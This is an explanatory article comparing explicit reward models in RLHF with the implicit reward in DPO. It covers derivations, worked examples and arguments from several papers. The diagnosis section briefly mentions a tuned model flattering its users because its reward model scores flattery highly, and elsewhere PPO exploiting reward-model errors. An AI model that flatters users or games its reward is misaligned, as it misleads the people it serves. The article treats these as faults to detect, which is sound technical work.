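# Explicit and implicit rewards: does a pretrained reward model give more in RL fine-tuning than in DPO?

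## How preference data becomes a reward, explicitly and implicitly

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) both tune a language model on judgements about which of two responses is better. Developers use them late in training, after the model has learned to continue text from a very large corpus and, usually, to imitate a smaller set of good answers written by people (supervised fine-tuning). Comparisons are attractive at this stage because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, in the survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

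RLHF trains a separate network, the reward model, to score any response, and then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. DPO adjusts the language model directly on the preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Researchers disagree about whether leaving out the reward model has drawbacks, and in particular whether one that already exists before tuning begins gives a developer something that DPO cannot. The disagreement is hard to follow without a little mathematics, because a model tuned with DPO also defines a reward.

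### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

A language model produces a response one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{k} \pi(y_k \mid x, y_{<k}).$$

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. The *reference policy* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model that tuning starts from, normally the supervised fine-tuned one. Both methods keep the tuned policy close to it.

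A *preference pair* consists of two responses to one prompt and a label for the better one. Liu and colleagues take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many language models. A user asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", and another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change. The user preferred the second answer. The usual notation is $(x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the winning response and $y_l$ is the losing one.

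Annotators often rank more than two responses at once. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors to produce the data for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following models. The contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 pairs. Labels can also come from a model. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a strong language model now picks the winner in most of the popular datasets for DPO.

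Labels are noisy, whoever supplies them. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons, so a sensible model of preferences has to predict probabilities rather than verdicts. The standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each response a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and makes the probability of a preference depend on the difference between two scores:

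$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance, and one whose reward is higher by 2 has an 88% chance.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by supposing that an annotator perceives each response's reward plus some random noise and picks the response with the larger total. If the noise terms are independent and follow a standard Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the result is exactly the sigmoid.

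The formula uses only differences between rewards, so comparisons cannot determine the reward's absolute level. Adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, and the constant added can differ from prompt to prompt. The derivation of DPO depends on this property.

The model also assumes that one number captures how good a response is and, in its plain form, that all annotators share the same underlying reward. Liu and colleagues warn that ignoring real differences between annotators can bias the estimate. Standard RLHF and plain DPO both rely on these assumptions, so they do little to distinguish the two methods.

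### The two-stage route

RLHF begins by fitting a reward model $r_\phi$, where $\phi$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. The fitting is by maximum likelihood: the training procedure looks for the weights that make the recorded labels most probable under Bradley-Terry, which amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

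A pair's loss is about 0.31 if the model scores the winner 1 point above the loser, and about 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point below. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the average loss.

The reward model is usually a language model with a small alteration. Ouyang and colleagues took a supervised fine-tuned model, removed the last layer, which normally converts the model's internal state into next-token probabilities, and trained the rest to output a single number. This reward model was separate from the policy and had 6 billion parameters even when the policy had 175 billion. They chose the smaller size partly to save computation and partly because training a larger reward model could be unstable. Because the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the reward, they then shifted all scores so that the human-written demonstrations averaged zero.

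Next comes the reinforcement learning, with the objective

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of responses that the policy generates. The second is the *KL penalty*. The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the average of $\log \pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model's scores become less trustworthy on text unlike its training data. It also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

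Developers cannot differentiate this objective directly because generating text means choosing discrete tokens, so they usually use proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm subtracts the penalty from the score. Another network, the value function, estimates the expected reward. PPO makes the response's tokens more probable if the result beats that estimate and less probable if it falls short, and it limits the size of each update to keep training stable. Zeng and colleagues describe several alternatives without a value function. For instance, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the average of the others. All of these methods need a scorer that can rate new responses during training.

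RL fine-tuning with a trained reward model does not need fresh labels. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues trained the reward model on rankings for 33,000 prompts, then ran PPO on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using the reward model to score the outputs.

### From the optimal policy to the DPO loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the same objective and ask what its exact solution looks like. Fix one prompt $x$ and any reward $r$. Writing out the divergence as an average and dividing everything by $-\beta$ turns the maximisation into

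$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right].$$

Since $r/\beta$ equals $\log \exp(r/\beta)$, the reward can move into the denominator of the fraction, which becomes $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. That expression is the reference policy reweighted in favour of high-reward responses. It is not yet a probability distribution, because it does not add up to 1 over all responses. It adds up to

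$$Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right),$$

the *partition function*. Dividing by $Z(x)$ gives a proper distribution,

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\exp\!\left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} r(x,y)\right),$$

and the quantity to minimise becomes $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The policy has no influence on $\log Z(x)$. The divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the optimal policy.

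This solution was already known, but it has little practical use on its own because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute for a language model. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, the size Zeng and colleagues give for Llama 3, there are about $10^{51}$ possible responses of ten tokens.

Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula around. Instead of asking which policy is best for a given reward, they asked for which reward a given policy is best. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

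$$r(x,y) = \beta \log Z(x) + \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The intractable term is still there, but it depends only on the prompt, so it is the same for both responses in a pair. Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between their rewards, and in the subtraction the two copies of $\beta \log Z(x)$ cancel:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right).$$

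Every quantity on the right is a probability that a language model can report. What remains is maximum likelihood again, with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in place of the unknown $\pi^*$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)\Big].$$

This is the reward-model loss from the two-stage route with one substitution. Where $r_\phi(x,y)$ stood, there is now

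$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)},$$

the *implicit reward*. A response has a positive implicit reward if tuning has made it more probable than it was under the reference policy, and a negative one if tuning has made it less probable. Lambert remarks that people often miss this point: they take DPO to train a policy instead of a reward model, when it fits both at once with the same weights.

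Each gradient step on the loss for a pair raises the log-probability of the winner $y_w$ and lowers that of the loser $y_l$, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(\hat r_\theta(x,y_l) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_w))$. The weight is large when the implicit reward ranks the pair incorrectly and small when it ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin. Rafailov and colleagues found that training without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

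In the original recipe the reference policy generates the responses and people label them. Developers often want to reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. If that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference policy on the winning responses, so that the dataset's text is not too improbable under it.

### An example with three responses

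Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference policy gives them probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, their true rewards are 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. The reference policy produces the best response, C, least often.

Multiplying each reference probability by $e^{r}$ gives 0.5, about 0.815 and about 1.478. These add up to $Z \approx 2.793$, and dividing each by $Z$ gives the optimal policy's probabilities, shown in the fourth column.

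| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Optimal probability | Log-ratio | Log-ratio plus log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.179 | −1.027 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | 1 | 0.292 | −0.027 | 1 |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 0.529 | 0.973 | 2 |

The optimal policy favours C but still sometimes gives the other answers. Always answering C would earn the full reward of 2 but incur a KL penalty of 1.61, for a net of 0.39. The reference policy would earn 0.70 with no penalty. The optimal policy earns an average reward of 1.35 with a penalty of 0.32, for a net of 1.03. A smaller $\beta$ reduces the penalty for moving away from the reference policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy would pick C more than 99.9% of the time.

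The calculation also works in reverse. Someone who sees only the two sets of probabilities can compute the log-ratios in the fifth column, which are the implicit rewards. Each is lower than the true reward by $\log Z$, which is 1.027. The differences between responses match those in the true rewards, so the implicit rewards predict the same preferences. C's reward is 2 higher than A's on either scale, so an annotator should prefer C 88% of the time.

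DPO has to learn those probabilities from preference labels, without being given the rewards 0, 1 and 2. At the start, the policy equals the reference policy, so all three implicit rewards are zero and the loss on any pair is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose annotators compare A with C many times and choose C in 88% of cases. Training raises C's implicit reward relative to A's until the gap is 2. At that gap, labels favouring A are rarer but each has a larger effect on the policy, so they balance the labels favouring C. With enough comparisons of this kind among all three responses, and a policy flexible enough to fit them, DPO reaches the probabilities in the optimal column of the table.

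### How alike the two rewards are

*Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares an *explicit reward model* and an implicit reward that are trained from the same starting language model, on the same preference pairs, with the same Bradley-Terry loss. They differ only in how they compute a reward from the network.

To compute an explicit reward, the network processes the prompt and response and produces a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that represents the text so far. In the common design, described in Lambert's textbook, a linear head computes the reward as a weighted sum of the hidden state at the last real token, $r_\phi(x,y) = \langle u, h_{x,y} \rangle$. The hidden state in LLaMA 7B has 4,096 entries, so the head needs only 4,096 weights. Liu and colleagues observe that if the rest of the network were frozen, fitting the head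 would be ordinary logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states, but in practice training adjusts the whole network.

For an implicit reward, the network keeps its original output layer and reports how probable each token of the response is. A response's probability is a product over tokens, so the log-ratio is a sum over tokens:

$$\hat r_\theta(x,y) = \beta \sum_k \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_k \mid x, y_{<k})}.$$

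If tuning makes the four tokens of a response 1.2, 1.0, 0.9 and 1.5 times as probable as they were under the reference policy, the whole response becomes 1.62 times as probable. The logarithm of 1.62 is 0.48, so at $\beta = 0.1$, the default setting of Rafailov and colleagues, the implicit reward is 0.048. Computing it requires both the tuned policy and the reference policy, whereas computing an explicit reward requires only the reward model.

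Raising the explicit reward of a response changes only its score, because the reward model does not generate the responses, whereas an implicit reward can rise only if the policy becomes more likely to produce that exact sequence of tokens. Under idealised conditions, training with either reward provably leads to the same policy, but Razin and colleagues find that in practice the two rewards generalise differently to responses outside the training data.

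### Pretrained reward models and the missing input

In one sense every reward model in RLHF comes pretrained, since its training ends before reinforcement learning begins. The phrase *pretrained reward model* usually means more than that: a scorer that somebody trained before the present tuning run, often on preference data other than the pairs at hand. It could be a public model built from a large general dataset, or one left over from an earlier project. (The word has nothing to do here with the pretraining of the underlying language model on raw text, which both methods rely on.)

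A pretrained reward model can be used directly in the second stage of RLHF, which needs prompts and a function that scores each response. The objective is the same wherever that function came from, so a developer who trusts an existing reward model can skip the first stage and start tuning without collecting new comparisons.

Plain DPO has no input for a pretrained reward model. According to Zeng and colleagues, RLHF takes preference data and a separate set of prompts, while DPO takes only preference data. The loss function that Rafailov and colleagues published as code takes the log-probabilities under the policy and the reference policy, the positions of the preferred and rejected responses, and $\beta$. A developer with an excellent reward model but no preference pairs therefore could not run plain DPO.

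A scorer can still influence DPO indirectly, by labeling the preference pairs. Rafailov and colleagues did this in an experiment on film reviews, using an existing sentiment classifier as the true reward. Their starting model wrote four continuations for each of 25,000 review openings, and the classifier's scores decided the winner in each of the six possible pairs per opening, giving 150,000 pairs. For comparison, they also trained with PPO, which received the classifier's score for every response it generated. DPO received only the order within each pair, so the label was the same whether the winner scored slightly higher or much higher.

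A developer who already has a pretrained reward model can keep it in the training loop, use it to label pairs for DPO, or leave it out and train on the comparisons at hand. Leaving it out is simplest, but how much is lost depends on how much information the reward model contains that those comparisons lack, and on how many more comparisons it would take to make up the difference.

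## The case for training a separate reward model

The argument for a separate reward model predates DPO by several years. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents on Atari games and simulated robots without giving them the game score or any other ready-made reward. Such agents learn from far more attempts than a person could watch, so people compared pairs of short clips of their behaviour, and a reward function fitted to those comparisons scored the rest. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and about an hour of human time was enough to teach some complex new behaviours.

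Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, turned this into a research programme. They proposed to separate learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it. People teach the goal to a reward model, and reinforcement learning finds the behaviour. They assume that for many tasks judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, which researchers now call the generation-verification gap. Where this is true, people can train a system to do things they couldn't do themselves. Leike and colleagues concede that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions, but say it holds again if the user also wants an explanation.

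Their argument doesn't transfer to DPO unchanged, because they compared a reward model with a person giving feedback on every interaction, whereas DPO reuses a stored set of preference pairs. In their design, people also keep labelling while the agent trains, so the reward model learns about the agent's new behaviour. A frozen pretrained reward model lacks that correction.

### A response that nobody compared

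As the policy changes during fine-tuning, it starts to generate responses unlike those in the dataset. A reward model can score these responses as they appear. DPO trains on static pairs, as *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) points out, and those pairs contain no labels for the new responses.

Take the three-response example again, with reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and $\beta = 1$. Suppose annotators compare A with B many times and never see C. They choose B 73% of the time, as a reward difference of 1 predicts. The DPO loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of A and B also differ by 1:

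$$\log\frac{\pi(B)}{0.3} - \log\frac{\pi(A)}{0.5} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(A)} = \frac{0.3}{0.5}\,e \approx 1.63.$$

C does not appear in the equation, so it can have almost any probability as long as A and B share the remainder in that ratio.

| Probability of C | Probability of A | Probability of B | Average DPO loss | Implicit reward of C minus that of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
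| 0.01 | 0.376 | 0.614 | 0.582 | −2.71 |
| 0.529 (the true optimum) | 0.179 | 0.292 | 0.582 | 2.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.038 | 0.062 | 0.582 | 4.08 |

A policy that almost never gives the best answer has the same loss as one that gives it nine times in ten. More labels on A and B would make the 1.63 estimate more precise but would not reduce the uncertainty about C.

C's final probability depends on where training starts. If the policy had an independent score for each response, every DPO step would move the scores of A and B by equal and opposite amounts, and C would finish at about 0.20, where it began, well short of the optimal 0.53. A real language model uses the same weights for all its responses, so an update on A and B also shifts C, in a direction that the labels don't determine.

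A reward model can supply the missing signal by scoring C. On a scale where A scores 0 and B scores 1, a score of 2 for C gives the RLHF objective a single best policy, in which C has its correct probability of 0.529. A score of 0 would give C a probability of 0.132, and a score of 4 would give it 0.892. The ratio of B's probability to A's is 1.63 in all three cases. The quality of the policy therefore depends on the accuracy of C's score. If C is really no better than A, a score of 4 leads to a policy that chooses a poor answer 89% of the time.

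If a reward model is fitted only to the A–B pairs, C is missing from its loss too. Its score for C then depends on how the network generalises from A and B, as the implicit reward's does. A pretrained reward model is more likely to score C well if its earlier training included comparisons relevant to responses like C. For this argument, that outside information matters more than having a separate network.

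Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) use a similar three-response case in a proof in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*. Their dataset has a single comparison, in which the first response beats the second, and the reference policy never produces the third. The DPO loss reaches its minimum whenever the second response has probability zero, so a policy that gives the first response 10% of the time and the third 90% minimises it. PPO cannot reach this policy because the KL penalty for producing the third response would be infinite. They also show that every policy PPO can reach, given perfect optimisation, minimises the DPO loss, so DPO's solutions include all of PPO's and some others.

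In that proof, the KL penalty excludes the third response, and the reward model provides no information about it. Xu and colleagues found much the same in a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses to each. Both DPO and the learned reward model overvalued some responses that the data did not cover. DPO raised the probability of one of them from 0.11 to 0.23, while in PPO the KL penalty, computed on fresh responses from the policy, limited the effect of this overvaluation. Some of PPO's protection therefore comes from sampling and would remain even with a mediocre reward model. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that PPO can still exploit a reward model's errors.

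DPO can also shift probability towards uncovered responses as a side effect. Its loss depends only on the margin between winner and loser, so the loss can fall while both become less probable, as long as the loser's probability falls faster. In *Lecture 6*, Lambert points to a run with a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the margin widened even as the winners' log-probability could drift down. The lost probability has to go to other responses, possibly ones nobody has judged. In his textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert calls this a potential reason for online methods to outperform DPO, but adds that its exact practical impact is not well known.

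### New prompts and new comparisons

A reward model can also score answers to prompts that no annotator has labelled, as it did in InstructGPT's PPO stage. Suppose a developer wants better answers to tax questions. If the reward model scores such answers well, the developer can add tax prompts to the reinforcement learning stage and pay only for computation, whereas plain DPO requires someone to produce and label pairs of answers.

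The general claim is that without a reward model, developers need new human comparisons each time tuning leads the policy to produce new kinds of responses. Pairs sampled from the reference policy show what is good and bad in that model's writing, but once the policy has stopped making its most obvious mistakes, they are little help in choosing between the responses it now produces. A developer relying on DPO and human labels would have to repeatedly sample from the improved policy, pay annotators to compare the responses, and tune again. A reward model can apply what it learned from the first round of comparisons to responses in the next round.

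*A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that an explicit reward model can learn general human preferences, apply them to unfamiliar data and smooth out noisy labels, whereas a DPO policy overfits its preference pairs and performs poorly on prompts unlike them. This is a strong claim, since both rewards can be fitted to the same pairs with the same loss. It also leaves out the labels needed to train the reward model. A pretrained reward model saves a developer from collecting some comparisons because someone collected them earlier, and it does so only where its scores are accurate.

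DPO also produces an implicit reward that could, in principle, score new answers in place of a separate reward model. In the discussion section of their paper, Rafailov and colleagues left open how DPO generalises outside its training data compared with learning from an explicit reward, and whether "self-labeling" would let it use unlabelled prompts as effectively. For example, the tuned policy could write two answers to a new prompt, use its implicit reward to pick the better one, and train on the resulting pair. In their summarisation experiment, DPO outperformed PPO even though PPO had extra unlabelled prompts, so more prompts do not guarantee a better policy.

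The amount saved depends on how hard the reward is to learn. Zhang, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *DDO-RM*, draw on recent theory in which the reward function can be statistically simpler than the best policy for it, and so can be learned from fewer comparisons. They stress that the theory uses stylised cases, and that direct policy learning can be preferable when the reward model's form cannot represent the true reward. Liu and colleagues similarly take the view that explicit reward modelling can be advantageous when comparisons are scarce, and that DPO is most attractive when the policy can capture the preferences adequately.

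### The size of a difference

As in the film-review experiment, a preference label omits how much better the winner was. If one program passes all ten of its tests and another passes nine, the label is the same as if the second had passed none. With one label per pair, the DPO loss also keeps falling as the margin grows, from 0.31 at a margin of 1 to 0.007 at a margin of 5, so minimizing it pushes the margin beyond a small value. PPO can use the test results directly and give the program that passes nine tests nine-tenths of the full reward.

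In *Why reward models are key for alignment*, an early 2024 essay in his newsletter Interconnects, Lambert objects that DPO pushes every pair "all the way into good or bad buckets". He regards the gradations of a scalar reward as a huge performance advantage for reinforcement learning, but he doesn't measure it. The advantage is clearest when the reward comes from a source that measures how much better one response is than another, such as a test suite. One-off preference labels don't include this information, so a reward model trained on them has to infer it from patterns across many pairs, as the implicit reward does.

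### Reusing and inspecting the scorer

Zhang and colleagues call the reward model "a reusable scalar evaluator of generated candidates". Leike and colleagues wanted to be able to plug a more capable agent into the same setup, and a developer of language models can similarly keep a reward model when switching to a better base model. The developer can also change the optimiser. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use reward scores to reweight the policy's probabilities over a set of candidate responses, then train the policy to match the reweighted probabilities. On a 410-million-parameter model, this method ranked 56.0% of held-out pairs correctly, against 52.4% for DPO. They call the result preliminary and note that DPO had no reward model, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to their update.

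A reward model can improve answers without any policy training. In *best-of-n* selection, a model writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If a reward model ranks C first in the three-response example, the chance of ending up with C is $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 20% for a single sample from the reference policy, 59% for best-of-4, and 97% for best-of-16. However, the model must generate $n$ responses for every query, which Rafailov and colleagues consider impractical even for moderate $n$.

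Training the reward model separately also helps with diagnosis. Leike and colleagues wanted to distinguish a misaligned reward model from a misaligned policy. If a tuned model flatters its users, its developer can check whether the reward model gives flattery high scores. If it does, the developer can retrain the reward model on examples of the fault before training another policy, or subtract a second model's score for flattery from the reward. Combining scores this way requires no new derivation.

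Lambert recommends building fixed comparisons to test a reward model for bias or for favouring particular viewpoints. He showed why such tests are useful by scoring a sentence with a public reward model as it grew word by word. "I love to walk the dog" scored 2.305, adding a comma and "what" lowered the score to −0.201, and two more words raised it to 2.377. The finished question scored 1.298. Reward models score complete responses more often than fragments, and Lambert reports that PPO users commonly give truncated responses much less weight because of such swings. Still, a developer can find this kind of fault in minutes, before it affects any policy. Developers can run similar tests on an implicit reward, though Interconnects describes them as more tedious.

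### Whether RLHF needs reinforcement learning

Lambert had set out his doubts about DPO a few months earlier, in December 2023, in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?*, though he and his colleagues had just used the method to tune a 70-billion-parameter model. His biggest open question was whether stable, large-scale RLHF depends on training the reward model separately from the policy. Based on many conversations, he wrote that leading laboratories clearly did this, and that DPO made it impossible. He also asked whether the implicit reward behaves like the output of an ordinary reward model, and how DPO can make up for lacking the feedback that comes from scoring fresh samples. He was also concerned that annotators might begin to express preferences in a new way. A developer could then train a new reward model and leave the reinforcement learning unchanged, whereas DPO would need a new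 derivation, which might not exist.

Lambert quotes a less tentative view from the RLHF researcher Raj Ammanabrolu, who considered DPO "not well suited to initial RLHF training on real data" because it lacks exploration and a reward. Starling's developers found in a preliminary trial that DPO did not significantly improve their 7-billion-parameter starting model, and they released a version trained with online reinforcement learning instead. They thought DPO had probably failed to help because the starting model had already been through another form of offline preference training. Nvidia reported that PPO did slightly better than DPO, but it trained DPO with a learning rate of $9 \times 10^{-6}$, about 18 times the $5 \times 10^{-7}$ that Lambert cites from more successful DPO work. Lambert judged the evidence inconclusive and thought that open projects suffered more from poor data, tools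 and evaluation than from their choice of optimiser.

In his textbook, Lambert is more willing to give reinforcement learning the advantage. He writes that DPO and its relatives came out "a hair behind" in several controlled studies. He still recommends that most practitioners start with these methods, because they are simple and the data often matters far more than the algorithm. He expects the gap to last because the rise of reasoning models trained mainly with reinforcement learning is drawing investment into the tools that RLHF also needs.

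## The case for doing without a reward model

A reward model can score new responses, but supporters of DPO can argue that if a developer trains it on the pairs at hand, everything it learns from the labels about human preferences is already in those pairs. The policy could have learned from them directly, with one loss function and no reinforcement learning to tune. A separate reward model is also another source of error, because if it fits the comparisons badly, the policy learns its mistakes however well the reinforcement learning works.

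### Where new information could come from

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, base this argument on the data-processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. It states that processing data cannot increase the information the data contain about their source. A photocopy can lose detail from a photograph, but it can't show anything the photograph missed. In RLHF the source is what people prefer, $H$, the data are the preference pairs, $D$, and the reward model $r_\phi$ is a processed version of the pairs. So

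$$I(H; r_\phi) \le I(H; D),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another.

Sampling from the policy doesn't get around this limit, because the reward model scores the new responses and no person looks at them. In InstructGPT's reinforcement learning stage, the scores only extended judgements that the contractors had already made. Swamy and colleagues add that a developer with a reward model could in theory compute the best policy without sampling anything, by working backwards from the last token of every possible response. That calculation is far too large to carry out, so developers sample instead.

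The inequality limits the available information but doesn't account for the work needed to use it. Swamy and colleagues use a Sudoku to explain how redundant samples might still help a policy learn. Filling in some squares makes the puzzle easier, even though the printed clues already determine the solution.

The argument also applies only to a reward model trained on the same pairs as the policy, so it doesn't cover a pretrained reward model that learned from other comparisons or was built on a stronger language model. A supporter of DPO can partly answer this by pointing out that the developer can train on the other comparisons directly with DPO. That isn't possible when the developer has the reward model but not its training data.

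### When both routes reach the same policy

The data-processing inequality doesn't determine how much the two-stage route loses. Swamy and colleagues prove that under idealised conditions it loses nothing, and both routes produce the same policy.

Their simplest theorem leaves out the reference policy. In place of the KL penalty, the reinforcement learning objective has a bonus for entropy, $\mathcal{H}(\pi)$, which measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. Direct training scores a response by its log-probability, $\log \pi(y \mid x)$, and adjusts the policy until those scores make the recorded labels as likely as possible under Bradley-Terry. Reward modelling does the same with a score $r(x,y)$. Suppose the reward model and the policy can represent exactly the same scoring functions. Both fits then minimise the same loss over the same functions, so they find the same one:

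$$\hat r(x,y) = \log \hat\pi(y \mid x).$$

The two-stage route still has to run reinforcement learning on $\hat r$. Substituting the equation above into the objective gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\hat r(x,y)] + \mathcal{H}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[\log \hat\pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi(y \mid x)\big] = -D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \hat\pi).$$

As in the derivation of DPO, the best possible value is zero, which the policy reaches only at $\pi = \hat\pi$. Reinforcement learning therefore produces the same policy as direct training, but with additional sampling and scoring.

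A second theorem restores the reference policy and proves the same result for DPO and KL-penalised RLHF. The theorems rest on these assumptions:

- Both routes use the same pairs and the Bradley-Terry loss.
- The reward model and the policy can represent the same scoring functions, apart from a constant for each prompt that comparisons cannot reveal.
- Every optimisation reaches its exact optimum.
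- For the version with a reference policy, the best policy of all, with no limit on the kind of model, is one that the developer's model can represent.

The list does not include the number of pairs or their coverage. If the pairs do not determine a preference, both routes leave it undetermined in the same way. In the earlier example where annotators compared only A and B, a reward model fitted to those comparisons could give C any score without changing its loss, and whichever policy reinforcement learning then produced would also minimise the DPO loss. The theorems therefore guarantee that the two routes have the same set of solutions, but two real training runs can still end at different solutions in that set.

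This also explains how the result is consistent with the proof by Xu and colleagues that DPO has solutions PPO cannot reach. Their reference policy gives one response zero probability. If DPO gives that response a positive probability, the response's implicit reward is infinite. No reward model with finite scores can match it, so the assumption of matching scoring functions fails.

Swamy and colleagues prove a related result for learning from human-written answers. In self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), the policy trains on pairs in which the human's answer always wins and the policy's own sample always loses. With a linear version of the loss, the samples contribute an average update of

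$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big] = \nabla_\theta \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \nabla_\theta 1 = 0.$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so the samples cancel out on average and the method becomes ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This holds regardless of what the models can represent.

The matching assumption has some basis, because developers often build the reward model and the policy from the same network and change only the last layer. Yet when Swamy and colleagues trained models this way, the version that used a reward model performed better. They therefore looked for the assumption that fails in practice, and they favour the two-stage route for tasks where judging an answer is easier than writing one.

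### When one of the models is too weak

Shi, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, drop the assumption that the models can represent what they need to. They still assume exact optimisation and give both methods unlimited comparisons, so any difference between them comes from the limits of the models. They measure a policy by its average true reward minus its KL penalty.

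Their proofs use three abstract responses. For a concrete version, suppose a policy can write the same answer in American spelling, in British spelling or in a mixture of the two. Readers give each consistent version a reward of 12 and the mixture 0. The reference policy writes each of the three a third of the time, and $\beta = 1$.

A weak reward model might score responses using only a linear function of their share of American spellings. The model must then give the mixture the average of the American and British scores, so it cannot represent what readers think. A weak policy can have the same defect, with the change in the mixture's log-probability always halfway between the changes for American and British, up to a shared constant. In the example, the weak policy also cannot make one consistent spelling more than about 55 times as likely as the other.

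| What the models can represent | General result | Value with RLHF in the example | Value with DPO in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both adequate | The methods tie | 11.59 | 11.59 |
| Policy too weak | RLHF is at least as good | 9.93 | 8.00 |
| Reward model too weak | DPO is at least as good | 8.00 | 11.59 |
| Both too weak | Either can win; they tie if their limits match | 8.00 | 8.00 |

When only the policy is weak, comparisons of American with mixed spelling push DPO's policy towards American, and comparisons of British with mixed spelling push it equally hard towards British. These effects cancel, so DPO leaves the policy at one third for each response. RLHF first learns the correct rewards and then searches for the best available policy. That policy favours one of the two good spellings, which it produces 87% of the time, and the mixture falls to 12%.

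When only the reward model is weak, the same conflict arises inside the reward model, and its best fit gives all three responses the same score. Reinforcement learning then has no reward differences to optimize, so it returns the reference policy. DPO doesn't have this limit and almost eliminates the mixture. This is the clearest theoretical case for doing without a reward model, because fitting one lost information that the comparisons contained.

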